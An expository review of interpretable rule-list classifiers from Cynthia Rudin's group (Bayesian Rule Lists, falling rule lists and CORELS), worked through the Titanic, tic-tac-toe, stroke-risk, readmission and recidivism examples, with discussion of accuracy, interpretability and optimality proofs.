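# Rule lists from Cynthia Rudin's group: Bayesian Rule Lists, falling rule lists and CORELS

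## What a rule list is and why good ones are hard to learn

A rule list, or decision list, is a model that classifies cases with a short series of if-then rules in a fixed order. The first rule that fits a case determines its class, and a default at the end covers every case that no rule fits. Expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s already stored knowledge as if-then rules. Rivest (1987) named the ordered form in *Learning Decision Lists* and gave an algorithm for learning it from examples.

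Between 2013 and 2018, Cynthia Rudin and her co-authors built three methods for learning rule lists from data, first while she was at MIT and then at Duke University. Bayesian Rule Lists, developed with Benjamin Letham, Tyler McCormick and David Madigan, weighs candidate lists by probability. The group compared it with CHADS2, a points score for stroke risk that doctors can work out by hand. Falling rule lists also require the risk to drop from each rule to the next. CORELS, by Elaine Angelino, Nicholas Larus-Stone, Daniel Alabi, Margo Seltzer and Rudin, finds the best list in a permitted set and proves that none in the set is better. Its best-known test compares it with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US criminal justice.

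This work rests on the hypothesis that many real data sets permit "predictive models that can be surprisingly ...", as Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*. They credited the idea to a 1993 paper by Robert Holte and thought that the computing tools to test it were only then becoming available. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, states the claim more narrowly, saying that for most problems with tabular data and noisy outcomes, very sparse models perform about as well as complicated black boxes. In tabular data, each column means something by itself, such as age or number of past strokes. Outcomes are noisy when two people with identical entries can have different results. The claim doesn't cover image recognition or language, where Rudin grants that large neural networks dominate.

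The hypothesis is awkward to test. Finding a small model that predicts well confirms it for one data set, but if a learning method returns a small model that predicts badly, there may still be a good one that the method failed to find.

### The Titanic list

Letham and colleagues introduce rule lists with the sinking of the Titanic in 1912. Dawson (1995), in *The "Unusual Episode" Data Revisited*, set out the figures from the British Board of Trade inquiry. They cover 2,201 people aboard and give each one's class of travel (or place in the crew), sex, age group (adult or child) and fate. The list for predicting survival has three rules and a default:

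- If the person is male and an adult, the chance of survival is 21%.
- Otherwise, if the person travelled in third class, it is 44%.
- Otherwise, if the person travelled in first class, it is 96%.
- Otherwise, it is 88%.

A forty-year-old man with a first-class ticket matches the male-adult rule, so his estimate is 21% and the list ends there for him. His ticket class is never checked. A six-year-old girl in third class does not match that rule, so she goes on to the third-class rule and matches it, and her estimate is 44%. In both cases, the matching rule is the full explanation of the prediction.

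The "if" part of a rule is its antecedent, which may contain several conditions, such as "male and adult". A rule captures a case if it is the first rule in the list to fit that case. The first-class rule fits the man of forty, but the male-adult rule comes earlier and captures him. An antecedent's support is the share of all cases it fits, regardless of its position in the list. The list's prefix is its antecedents in order, without the default.

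Order matters because each rule changes who is left for the rules below it. *Social Class and Survival on the S.S. Titanic* (Hall, 1986) counts 706 people in third class, of whom 178, or 25%, survived. The male-adult rule captures the 462 adult men among them, leaving 244 women and children for the third-class rule. Of those, 103 survived, or 42%, close to the 44% in the list. If the third-class rule moved to the top, it would capture all 706 passengers, and the girl's estimate would fall to about 25%.

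So readers can't safely interpret a rule apart from its list. For example, "Third class, 44%" doesn't give the survival rate for third class as a whole. Segal and Etzioni (1994), in *Learning Decision Lists Using Homogeneous Rules*, repeated an older complaint that this dependence on earlier rules makes decision lists hard to understand. The problem is minor with three rules but grows with the length of the list. However, a short list can miss differences between groups. By Hall's count, 33% of first-class men survived and only 8% of second-class men, but the list gives both groups a 21% chance of survival.

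A decision tree also sorts cases by conditions, but each condition sends cases down one of two paths. Either path may lead to further conditions before it ends in a leaf, which holds the prediction. A rule list is a one-sided tree in which a case that fits a rule gets its prediction at once, and any other case moves on to the next rule. Turning each path from the root to a leaf into a rule converts a tree into a list, though the list may be long. Rivest proved that lists with at most *k* conditions per rule can express everything that trees of depth *k* can, and more. Because the two forms are so close, the long experience with learning trees is directly relevant to learning lists.

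### Greedy learning

Rivest's algorithm builds a list from the top. It searches the antecedents with at most *k* conditions until it finds one whose matching examples all have the same label. It adds that antecedent and label as the next rule, deletes the matching examples, and repeats on the rest until none remain. This is greedy learning, which means building a model by choosing what looks good at each step without revisiting earlier steps.

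In Rivest's setting, the greedy algorithm finds a list that classifies every example correctly whenever such a list exists. If a list classifies all the examples correctly, it also correctly classifies whichever ones remain after the algorithm deletes some, so the algorithm can always continue. The list it finds may be much longer than necessary, however. Rivest pointed out that finding the shortest one is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time, and he left noisy examples as an open problem.

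Most real data are noisy. On the Titanic, some men in every class lived and others died, so no list built from these columns can be perfect. Segal and Etzioni stressed that Rivest's guarantee requires rules that are 100% accurate. Without such rules, a learner has to use imperfect ones, and the accuracy of the list then depends on how they overlap. Suppose two rules each apply to 50 of 100 cases and are right about 40 of them. If they apply to different cases, the list is right 80% of the time. If they share 40 cases, the list covers only 60, and the second rule decides just 10 of those, which may be exactly the 10 it gets wrong. Accuracy on the covered cases would then be 40 out of 60, or 67%.

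Greedy list learners such as CN2 (1989) deal with overlap by learning each new rule only from the examples that earlier rules have not captured, so each later rule is learned from fewer examples. They also keep every rule they learn, so a poor choice at the top permanently weakens the list.

The standard tree learners, CART (Leo Breiman and colleagues, 1984) and C4.5 (Ross Quinlan, 1993), work similarly. They pick the condition that best separates the labels by some local measure, split the data on it, and do the same within each part. Afterwards they prune branches that add little, but they never go back to repair a bad split. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey from Rudin's group, illustrates this drawback with Monk 2, a small classic benchmark. CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.4% of the test cases correctly. GOSDT, a later method that searches for the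 best balance of accuracy and size, produced a tree with 9 leaves that classified 73.2% correctly.

Monk 2 is a favourable example. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, cite comparisons in which greedy trees were one to two percentage points less accurate than optimal ones on average, and as many as ten points less accurate on some data sets. They also find that greedy splits reduce accuracy when made near the root but have almost no effect near the leaves. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether optimal trees predict new cases better, and finds that they are smaller and more accurate on average, provided that the user tunes their settings.

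These figures matter for the hypothesis about small models. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and Rudin objects that he was grading CART rather than trees in general. Her logic is sound, since a greedy learner can miss a good small tree even when one exists. But on the typical data set the gap is one or two points, which justifies only a modest correction to Breiman's grade. The correction is large on only some data sets.

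### The tic-tac-toe test

Data with a known right answer help to show whether a learner misses a good model. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame* (1991) data set contains all 958 boards on which a game can end when X moves first, and the task is to tell whether X has won. There are eight ways to get three in a row, so eight rules with three conditions each, plus the default "X has not won", classify every board correctly.

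Letham and colleagues tested Bayesian Rule Lists and six other methods on these boards with five-fold cross-validation. They split the boards into five parts, or folds, of about 192 each, trained every method on four folds and measured its accuracy on the fifth. They repeated this until each fold had served once as the test set, then averaged the five results. A method cannot do well by memorizing boards, because the test boards are not in its training data.

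*Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame database* (Aha, 1991) gives X's share of wins as 65.3%, so guessing "X won" every time would score 65%. Bayesian Rule Lists recovered the eight winning lines in every round and scored 100%. C5.0, the successor to C4.5, reached 94% and CART 90%, although a tree can represent the answer exactly. Random forests, which combine the votes of hundreds of trees, and support vector machines, another black-box method, both reached 99%. Bayesian CART, which samples trees at random instead of growing one greedily, reached only 71%, apparently because its search got stuck among poor trees.

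The comparison was not quite even, because Letham and colleagues set their method in advance to favor about eight rules with about three conditions each, which is the exact shape of the solution. Aha also records that CN2, a greedy rule learner, had reached 98.1% on the same boards in 1991, training on 70% of them and testing on the rest. Much of the error of C5.0 and CART probably came from splitting on one square at a time, since a single square reveals little about who won, whereas a rule can test a whole line at once. The test shows that greedy tree learners can miss a perfect small model. Because the game has no noise, the result is not evidence that good small models exist for medical or criminal records.

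Accuracy is a suitable measure for tic-tac-toe, where every board has a definite answer, but it misleads when the outcome is rare. If one patient in ten has a stroke, predicting "no stroke" for everybody is 90% accurate but useless. For such problems, the group reports the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

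Four invented Titanic passengers illustrate how AUC is calculated. A first-class woman (96% on the list) and an adult man (21%) survived; a third-class child (44%) and another adult man (21%) died. Pairing each survivor with each victim makes four pairs. The woman ranks above both victims, scoring two points. The surviving man ranks below the child, scoring zero, and ties with the other man, scoring half a point. The AUC is 2.5 out of 4, or 0.625. Ties are common with rule lists because everyone a rule captures receives the same estimate.

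### Antecedent mining and the number of possible lists

Bayesian Rule Lists and CORELS begin with antecedent mining, which lists every antecedent that fits enough cases and has few enough conditions. The learner then only has to choose among these and order them, rather than build antecedents condition by condition during the search. Letham and colleagues used FP-Growth, a standard mining algorithm, but any exhaustive miner with the same two limits returns the same collection.

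Letham and colleagues' stroke data had 4,148 factors, mostly drugs and medical conditions, which form about 8.6 million pairs. They kept only antecedents with at most two conditions and a support of at least 10%, which left between 2,162 and 2,240, depending on the fold. The support limit also excludes any factor present in fewer than one patient in ten, even if it strongly predicts stroke. Their miner did not produce negations such as "not diabetes", and it needed continuous quantities like age to be converted into brackets or cut-offs.

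Even a short menu of antecedents allows an enormous number of lists, because order counts. With *M* antecedents there are *M* choices for the opening rule, *M* − 1 for the next, and so on, which makes *M*!/(*M* − *k*)! different lists of *k* rules. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, add these up over all permitted lengths to bound the size of the search. For 100 antecedents the sum runs as follows:

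| Rules in the list | Possible ordered lists |
|---|---:|
| 0 (default only) | 1 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 9,900 |
| 3 | 970,200 |
| 4 | 94,109,400 |
| 5 | 9,034,502,400 |
| Total | 9,129,592,001 |

A computer that checked a million lists per second would finish these 9.1 billion in about two and a half hours. With 2,200 antecedents, roughly the number in the stroke data, there are about 5 × 10¹⁶ lists of five rules, and the same computer would need about 1,600 years. Bayesian Rule Lists therefore samples lists, most of them short, while CORELS skips whole families of lists after proving that they cannot contain a better list than the best found so far.

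## Bayesian Rule Lists for stroke and falling rule lists for triage, 2013 to 2015

Bayesian Rule Lists ranks candidate lists by posterior probability, which is how probable each list is given the data. This is proportional to the list's prior probability times its likelihood. The prior favors short lists with simple rules, and the likelihood is high when the rules separate the outcomes well.

### The prior, the likelihood and the search

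The prior is a procedure for drawing a list at random. It first draws the number of rules from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, whose average is the expected length set by the user. For each rule, it draws the number of conditions from a second Poisson distribution, restricted to the sizes that antecedent mining produced. It then picks an unused antecedent of that size, with equal chance for each. For their stroke data, Letham and colleagues set the expected length to 3 and the expected number of conditions to 1, with at most two conditions per rule. Under these settings, a list is 4.4 times as likely to have three rules as six, and a rule is twice as likely to have one condition as two. All lists of a given length also share that length's probability, so a particular long list usually starts out far less probable than a particular short one.

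For the likelihood, suppose a rule captures ten patients, three of whom had strokes. Under the model, the ten share one unknown risk, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the outcomes are observed. Averaging the probability of their outcomes over those values gives a factor of 3! × 7!/11!, or 1/1,320. In general, a rule that captures *a* patients with strokes and *b* without contributes *a*! *b*!/(*a* + *b* + 1)!, and the list's likelihood is the product of these factors over all its rules and the default. This is a Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood with two outcomes.

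A new rule that captured exactly the three stroke patients and left the other seven would replace 1/1,320 with 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/32, which is about 41 times as high. A rule that split the ten into two groups of five, with two strokes in one and one in the other, would give 1/60 × 1/30, or 1/1,800, which is lower than 1/1,320. An uninformative rule therefore makes a list less probable even before the prior penalizes its length.

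The model estimates the ten patients' risk of stroke as (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 33%, as if the rule had captured one extra patient with a stroke and one without. It also gives a 95% credible interval of about 11% to 61%, a range that contains the true risk with 95% probability if the model is right. With 300 strokes in 1,000 patients, the two extra patients barely change the estimate, which is 30%.

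There are too many lists to score one by one, so the method takes a random walk among them. At each step it proposes at random to move, add or remove a rule. It tends to accept changes that make the list more probable and accepts others only some of the time. The acceptance rates are set so that the walk visits each list in proportion to its posterior probability. Letham and colleagues ran three walks from different starting lists, discarded the first half of each and checked that the three agreed. They also tested the method on data simulated from known five-rule lists. As the number of cases rose from 100 to 5,000, the sampled lists got closer to the true one.

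The method can use the sampled lists in two ways. BRL-point is a single readable list, the most probable one among those of about average length and complexity. Letham and colleagues limited the choice to those lists because the prior can make the most probable list overall much shorter than is typical of the sample. BRL-post averages the predictions of all the sampled lists, and they accept that the result is not interpretable. They suggest showing users a few of the lists as example explanations, but a single list can give a patient a different risk estimate from BRL-post's.

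### The stroke study

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Anticoagulant drugs lower the risk but can cause bleeding, so doctors want to know which patients need them. The CHADS2 score gives one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, age 75 or over and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke, transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") or thromboembolism (a clot that blocks a vessel). CHA2DS2-VASc, an update from 2010, gives two points for age 75 or over and adds one each for vascular disease, age 65 to 74 and female sex.

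Letham and colleagues took their patients from the insurance claims of 11.1 million people on Medicaid, the US program for people with low incomes. They selected all 12,586 who had a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and a full year of records on either side of it. Of these, 1,786 (14%) had a stroke in the following year. The candidate predictors were 4,146 drugs and conditions from each patient's earlier records, plus age and sex. The team used five-fold cross-validation, and one of the folds produced this list:

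- If the patient has hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) and is over 60, the stroke risk is 58.9%.
- Otherwise, if the patient has a cerebrovascular disorder, it is 47.8%.
- Otherwise, if the patient has had a transient ischaemic attack, it is 23.8%.
- Otherwise, if the patient has a blocked or narrowed carotid artery without infarction, it is 15.8%.
- Otherwise, if the patient has had an altered state of consciousness and is over 60, it is 16.0%.
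- Otherwise, if the patient is 70 or younger, it is 4.6%.
- Otherwise, it is 8.7%.

A patient aged 75 with hypertension and a past transient ischaemic attack scores 4 on CHADS2, with one point for age, one for hypertension and two for the attack. If the patient has neither of the conditions above the attack on the list, the list gives a stroke risk of 23.8%, based on the attack alone. Another patient of 75 with heart failure, hypertension and diabetes, but none of the conditions on the list, also scores 4 on CHADS2, but the list gives a risk of only 8.7%.

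Letham and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 8,368 women and the 4,218 men separately. The mean AUCs were as follows:

| Method | All patients | Women | Men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BRL-point | 0.756 | 0.747 | 0.738 |
| CHADS2 | 0.721 | 0.717 | 0.730 |
| CHA2DS2-VASc | 0.677 | 0.671 | 0.701 |
| CART | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.581 |
| C5.0 | 0.704 | 0.707 | 0.539 |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.755 | 0.739 |
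| Support vector machine | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.753 |
| Random forests | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.773 |
| BRL-post | 0.775 | 0.765 | 0.778 |

The readable list clearly beat the greedy trees and came within 0.02 of random forests. BRL-post matched random forests but is not readable. Bayesian Rule Lists took about 21 minutes to train per fold, against nearly 12 hours for random forests. Logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of factors, was slightly more accurate than the readable list and took three seconds.

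### Is the list more accurate than CHADS2?

Letham and colleagues describe their model as "as interpretable as CHADS2, but more accurate". The gain in AUC was 0.035 on the full data but only 0.008 among men, well below the standard deviation between folds of about 0.03, though each men-only list was also trained on far fewer patients. The comparison favored their model. Cross-validation kept the test patients out of training, but they came from the same database as the training patients, with the same coding habits, while CHADS2 was developed elsewhere. Testing both on a third database would be fairer, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

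Much of the list's accuracy comes from detecting earlier strokes. Letham and colleagues note that its first half covers the patient's history of stroke, in order of severity. *An Interpretable Stroke Prediction Model Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis* (2013), an earlier paper by Letham, Rudin and colleagues, presented a similar list for the same patients. It used a different prior and reached an AUC of 0.750. That list also gives the average risk of the patients who reach each rule, which is enough to calculate how many each rule captures. Its first two rules, for hemiplegia and cerebrovascular disorder, capture about 15% of the patients and about half of all the strokes.

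CHADS2 also depends heavily on stroke history. Reps, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility and evaluation of a large-scale external validation approach for patient-level prediction*, tested it on a later extract of the same Medicaid database, using only women with no earlier stroke. Its AUC was 0.56 overall and 0.54 among those aged 65 or over, whereas its AUC for women in the rule-list study was 0.717. The two groups differ in other ways, since Reps and colleagues also excluded women who had already taken anticoagulants and counted only strokes with a hospital or emergency visit. They did not test the rule list, so it is unknown whether it would still outperform CHADS2 among patients without a past stroke.

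Claims may also record continuing care for an old stroke as a new one. A model that detects old strokes would then score well without forecasting new ones. Lower rates elsewhere give some reason to suspect this of the 14% stroke rate. Reps and colleagues found 4.6% among their women. *A New Risk Scheme to Predict Ischemic Stroke and Other Thromboembolism* (Singer, Chang and colleagues, 2013) reported 1.9% a year, including other clots, among 25,306 patients not taking the anticoagulant warfarin. Repeat strokes and sicker patients could explain part of the gap.

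Direct evidence on the codes' accuracy is mixed. *Validity of Diagnostic Codes for Acute Stroke in Administrative Databases*, a systematic review, found that the main code for ischaemic stroke (a stroke caused by a blockage) was correct at least 82% of the time in 20 of 27 studies. A related code for blocked arteries leading to the brain was correct at most 71% of the time in 14 of 19 studies. These figures don't show how many of the errors were old strokes, and the rule-list paper does not specify which codes counted as a stroke.

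The ranking of the two points scores is unusual too. Letham and colleagues found that CHADS2 performed much better than its successor, CHA2DS2-VASc, and suggested that adding up points is a poor model of stroke risk. But in four earlier comparisons from Britain, Sweden and Taiwan that Reps and colleagues list, CHA2DS2-VASc did as well as CHADS2 or better. The results probably differ because past strokes dominate the Medicaid data. A past stroke counts for two of the six possible points on CHADS2 but only two of nine on CHA2DS2-VASc.

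Guidelines still use points scores. The 2024 European guideline uses CHA2DS2-VA, which drops the point for female sex. As Dan and Martinez-Rubio explain in *The 2024 European Society of Cardiology Atrial Fibrillation Guidelines*, it excludes only patients with a score of 0 from anticoagulants, and doctors should consider the drugs at a score of 1. The decision therefore depends on recognizing very low risk, whereas the rule list makes its finest distinctions among patients who would nearly all get the drugs anyway. At the low end, it assigns a stroke risk of 4.6% to everyone aged 70 or under whom no earlier rule captures. That group includes a healthy fifty-year-old, who scores 0 on CHA2DS2-VA, and a seventy-year-old with heart failure, hypertension and diabetes, who scores 4.

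*Development and validation of the GLORIA-AF Stroke Weighted Risk Score* (2026) tested the current score, CHA2DS2-VA, on 8,309 patients and found a C-index of 0.616. For yes-or-no outcomes, the C-index is equivalent to AUC. A new score with weighted factors did better, reaching 0.652.

### Is it as easy to read?

Letham and colleagues based the claim of equal interpretability on size. Their lists had seven lines, and the two points scores use five and eight factors. They did not test readers. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) did test readers in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, but they compared Bayesian lists with their own kind of model, the decision set, rather than with CHADS2. A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules, each of which applies on its own. It needs a default for cases that no rule fits and a tie-breaker for cases where rules conflict.

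The participants were 47 Stanford students on a data mining course. Each saw either a decision set or a Bayesian list for diagnosing six diseases, then answered ten true-or-false questions and described in words the patients to whom the model assigned two of the diseases. The results were:

| Measure | Decision set | Bayesian list |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
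| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Average time per true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

A common mistake with the lists was to describe a rule without excluding the patients whom earlier rules had captured. This supports the old complaint, which Segal and Etzioni repeated, that the rules of a list are hard to understand on their own. The time per description for lists is rough because it is based only on correct answers, of which there were probably fewer than ten.

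The tasks suited decision sets, because describing everyone with a given disease from a rule list means combining rules from different parts of it. Finding one patient's prediction only requires reading down to the first match. The Bayesian list in the study also had 11 rules and covered several diseases, whereas the stroke list has six rules and one outcome. The study is therefore good evidence that people misread longer lists when using them to describe groups, but little evidence about how well a doctor can use a short list for a single patient. Lakkaraju and colleagues also found the Bayesian lists slightly less accurate than decision sets on all three data sets, with AUCs lower by 0.02 to 0.03.

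### Falling rule lists

A doctor who wants to see the most urgent patients first would like a list with the riskiest groups at the top. The stroke list does not quite provide this, because its estimated risk rises from 15.8% at the fourth rule to 16.0% at the fifth, and from 4.6% for younger patients to 8.7% for everyone left. In *Falling Rule Lists*, Wang and Rudin (2015) required that the estimated risk never rise from one rule to the next. A doctor looking for high-risk patients can then stop at any point, knowing that nobody further down has a higher estimate.

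The method works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The default gets a base value, and each rule's odds equal those of the line below it times a multiplier of at least 1. In a list of two rules with a base of 0.1 and multipliers of 5 and 4, the default has odds of 0.1, the rule above it has 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the top rule has 0.5 × 4 = 2. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives risks of 67% for the top rule, 33% for the next and 9% for the default. Since no multiplier can be less than 1, the risk never rises from one line to the next in any list the method considers.

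To find the most probable list, Wang and Rudin used simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse list in order to escape a dead end. For 961 breast masses seen on mammograms, it took 35 seconds to produce the following list:

| Rule | Risk of malignancy | Cases captured |
|---|---:|---:|
| Irregular shape, age 60 or over | 85% | 230 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin, age 45 or over | 78% | 64 |
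| Ill-defined margin, age 60 or over | 69% | 39 |
| Irregular shape | 63% | 153 |
| Lobular shape, density 2 or more | 40% | 63 |
| Round shape, age 60 or over | 26% | 46 |
| Default | 10% | 366 |

The first four rules capture about half the cases and 370 of the 445 cancers. The list is less useful for ruling cancer out, because 38 of the 366 cases in the default group were malignant.

Wang and Rudin mainly tested falling rule lists by predicting which of 7,944 patients would return to a US hospital within 30 days of discharge, using preliminary data with more than 30 features. The list starts with patients who had bed sores and had missed appointments, whose readmission risk is 33%, and ends with a default risk of 0.9% for patients who match none of the rules. The first six rules cover 31% of the patients and about 80% of the readmissions. In five-fold cross-validation, falling rule lists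 reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.82 for logistic regression, 0.79 for random forests, 0.62 for a support vector machine and 0.52 for CART. Two lists built from the rules of nFoil, an older rule learner, scored 0.75 each. Wang and Rudin could not explain why the support vector machine did so badly.

Requiring falling risks reduced performance more clearly on four public data sets, where falling rule lists scored between 0.03 and 0.06 below the best method. The largest gap was on spam detection (0.91 against 0.97). Falling rule lists still matched or beat CART on all four data sets.

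*An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists* (Chen and Rudin, 2018) replaced the Bayesian model with a score to minimize. The score is the error rate plus a penalty for each rule, and the user can make a missed positive count more than a false alarm. If a miss counts nine times as much, the best list contains no rule with a risk of 10% or less, because leaving such cases to the default gives a lower score. The program builds lists at random, rule by rule, and skips any antecedent that cannot lead to a better list than the best so far. On records of 45,211 calls from a bank's marketing campaign, the program tended to find better-scoring lists faster than the Bayesian version, although the Bayesian version was not designed to minimize this score. The resulting lists made predictions comparable to those of standard tree methods and random forests.

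A strict falling constraint can forbid a sensible rule because of a difference that could easily be luck. Chen and Rudin give the example of a rule that captures 11 cases, 8 of them positive (73%), and leaves 8 cases, 6 of them positive (75%). The constraint forbids this rule because the positive rate would rise by two points down the list. Their "softly falling" lists allow such a rise at a penalty and then lower the second estimate to 73%.

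Because the search is random, it cannot prove that its final list is the best possible. Chen and Rudin thought that an exhaustive search of falling lists was feasible because CORELS had already done one for ordinary rule lists, but almost none of the reasoning behind CORELS applied to falling lists.

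## How CORELS finds the best rule list and proves it, 2017 onwards

Random searches like these also leave the user not knowing how much better the best list would be, even when several runs agree. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) removes this doubt for ordinary rule lists by scoring or ruling out every list in the permitted set. If the best list predicts badly, the search isn't the cause, because no other list in the set would have done better on the training data.

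### Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists

*Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists* (Yang, Rudin and Seltzer, 2016) was an intermediate step. It kept the posterior probability from Bayesian Rule Lists as the score but made the search faster. The program stores each antecedent as a bit vector, a string with a one for each case the antecedent fits and a zero for every other case. To find which cases a rule captures, it takes the rule's string and sets to zero the positions of cases that earlier rules have captured. Processors can do this for many cases at once. In a test on census data, the new code ran over 100 times faster than the original.

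Yang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the posterior probability of any list with a given prefix. In their tic-tac-toe example, one prefix tests whether O holds the bottom middle square, and then whether O holds another single square. On one training fold, no list with this prefix can have a log posterior above −272.5. The program had already found a list with −105.0, so none of those lists can be the best. The limit for a prefix of two winning lines for O is −35.9, so a list with that prefix could still be the best. However, the program applied this check only to the first rule of each new starting list. The rest of the search was random, and it ended without proving that its list was the best.

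CORELS reuses the bit-vector library but searches systematically, with much tighter limits.

### The score and the search

The score that CORELS minimizes is the error rate on the training data plus a length penalty, λ, for each rule:

score = (errors ÷ cases) + λ × (number of rules)

The default does not count as a rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must lower the error rate by more than one percentage point to be worth adding. A rule with two conditions adds the same penalty as a rule with one. Each rule predicts whichever outcome is more common among the training cases it captures, so the prefix determines the whole list. The list predicts "yes" or "no" rather than a risk, although a user can work out what share of the cases captured by each rule are positive.

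CORELS uses branch and bound, a standard technique for problems with too many candidates to check individually. It starts from the empty prefix and adds one rule at a time. For each prefix, it calculates a lower bound, which is the prefix's own errors as a share of all cases plus its length penalty. New rules go below the existing ones and can't change which cases those capture, so every extension keeps the prefix's errors. Because the penalty can only grow, no extension can score below the bound.

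Suppose there are 1,000 cases, λ is 0.01 and the best score so far is 0.30. A prefix of two rules misclassifies 285 of the cases it captures. Every list that begins with this prefix must score at least 0.285 + 0.02 = 0.305, whatever rules follow, so the program discards them all.

Another two-rule prefix makes 275 errors, which gives a floor of 0.295. This is below 0.30, but any extension has at least three rules, so it scores at least 0.275 + 0.03 = 0.305. The program can therefore discard all the extensions without examining them, a step called lookahead. The two-rule list itself could still score below 0.30, but only if its default makes fewer than five errors.

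When no prefixes remain to extend, the program has scored or ruled out every list, so the best one found is proven optimal. A search that stops early still limits how far the best list found can be from optimal. If the best score so far is 0.30 and the lowest floor among the waiting prefixes is 0.28, no list can beat the current one by more than 0.02.

### Three more ways to discard lists

The first of these is a minimum support. In a best list, every rule must correctly classify at least a share λ of all the cases. Otherwise, deleting the rule would improve the list, lowering the penalty by λ and raising the error rate by less than λ. With 1,000 cases and λ = 0.01, each rule must get at least ten cases right, so antecedent mining can skip any antecedent that fits fewer than ten cases without losing the best list. The 10% support limit in the stroke study had no such justification. The limit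 on conditions per antecedent still restricts which lists CORELS can find.

The permutation bound applies to prefixes with the same antecedents in different orders. Together, those antecedents capture the same cases in any order, so they leave the same cases for the rules below. Any continuation therefore adds the same errors to each version, and the program only needs to keep the version with the fewest errors so far. For 100 antecedents and lists of up to five rules, the bound alone cuts the number of possible lists from 9.1 billion to at most about 390 million.

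The equivalent-points bound accounts for errors that noise in the data makes unavoidable. Suppose 20 people match on every antecedent, but 12 were charged with a new crime and 8 were not. Every rule list gives all 20 the same prediction, so it gets at least 8 of them wrong. The program can raise a prefix's floor by adding the unavoidable errors among the cases the prefix doesn't capture. In the example with 1,000 cases, a two-rule prefix with 200 errors has a floor of 0.22. If the uncaptured cases contain 75 unavoidable errors, the floor rises to 0.295, and lookahead then eliminates all the prefix's extensions.

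Two data structures make these checks fast. A prefix tree stores each rule as a node, so each path down from the root is a prefix, and prefixes with the same beginning share nodes. Each node records its floor, and when the program adds a rule, it only has to count the errors among the newly captured cases. A symmetry-aware map records the best order found so far for each set of antecedents. If a new order has a lower floor, the program deletes the old one and every prefix that extends it. Otherwise it drops the new one.

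### How much each part matters

Angelino and colleagues measured how much each part of CORELS contributes by removing one part at a time. They did this on two data sets. The first records whether people in Broward County, Florida, were charged with a new crime within two years, and the test on it used 122 antecedents and λ = 0.005. The second, from the New York Civil Liberties Union, records whether police found a weapon on people they had stopped and then frisked or searched, and the test on it used 46 antecedents and λ = 0.01.

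| Version | Recidivism data | Stop-and-frisk data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full CORELS | 0.98 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Shortest prefixes first, instead of lowest floor first | 1.1 times slower | 2.0 times slower |
| No support bounds | 1.5 times slower | 1.1 times slower |
| No lookahead | 13.3 times slower | 1.6 times slower |
| No symmetry-aware map | 8.4 times slower | over 68 times slower |
| No equivalent-points bound | over 180 times slower | 3.8 times slower |

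The figures with "over" come from runs that did not finish. Without the equivalent-points bound, the recidivism search used about 250 gigabytes of memory before the team stopped it. The recidivism data describe more than 6,000 people by only 13 yes-or-no features, and many people with identical features have different outcomes, which probably explains why the bound matters so much there. Such noise prevents any list from being very accurate, but it can make it easier to prove which list is best.

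On the recidivism data, the full method checked about 28 million prefixes and took about 36 seconds on a laptop. Checking all prefixes of up to five rules by brute force would take about nine hours. That search would include the best list, which has three rules, but would not prove that no list of six or more rules is better. Checking all 5.0 × 10²⁰ prefixes of up to ten rules would take about 21 million years. Angelino and colleagues estimate that CORELS would have taken 13.5 days on a computer from 1984, the year CART appeared.

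Most of the time goes into the proof. On the stop-and-frisk data, the averages over ten training sets were as follows:

| λ | Time to find the best list | Total time, including proof | Rules in the best list |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.04 | 0.002 seconds | 0.61 seconds | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds | 3 |
| 0.0025 | 56 seconds | 1,600 seconds | 6 to 10 |

A user who only wants a good list could often stop within seconds, but without the proof would not know that the search had already found the best one. The table also shows that a small λ makes the search harder, because it allows longer lists and so leaves far more prefixes to consider.

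The number of cases matters much less, because extra cases only make the bit vectors longer. In *Systems Optimizations for Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists*, Larus-Stone, Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS on a laptop with λ = 0.01. A larger set of police stops, with 566,839 rows, took 80 seconds, while a breast cancer data set with 684 rows took 53 minutes. Angelino and colleagues warn that proofs are hard when many relevant features are strongly correlated, because many different lists then score almost equally well. They do not discuss the breast cancer data, but correlated tumor measurements could explain the long running time.

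### What the certificate covers

The certificate proves that no list built from the given antecedents has a better score on the training data at the chosen λ. The choice of antecedents, data and λ affects which list is best. ProPublica, the news organization that published the recidivism data, had divided ages into under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45. Angelino and colleagues used narrower brackets for young people, and the best list then began with a rule for males aged 18 to 20. That rule would have been impossible with the original brackets, and CORELS would have found a different list and proved it optimal too. Similarly, the stop-and-frisk lists of two, three and six to ten rules are all optimal, each for its own λ.

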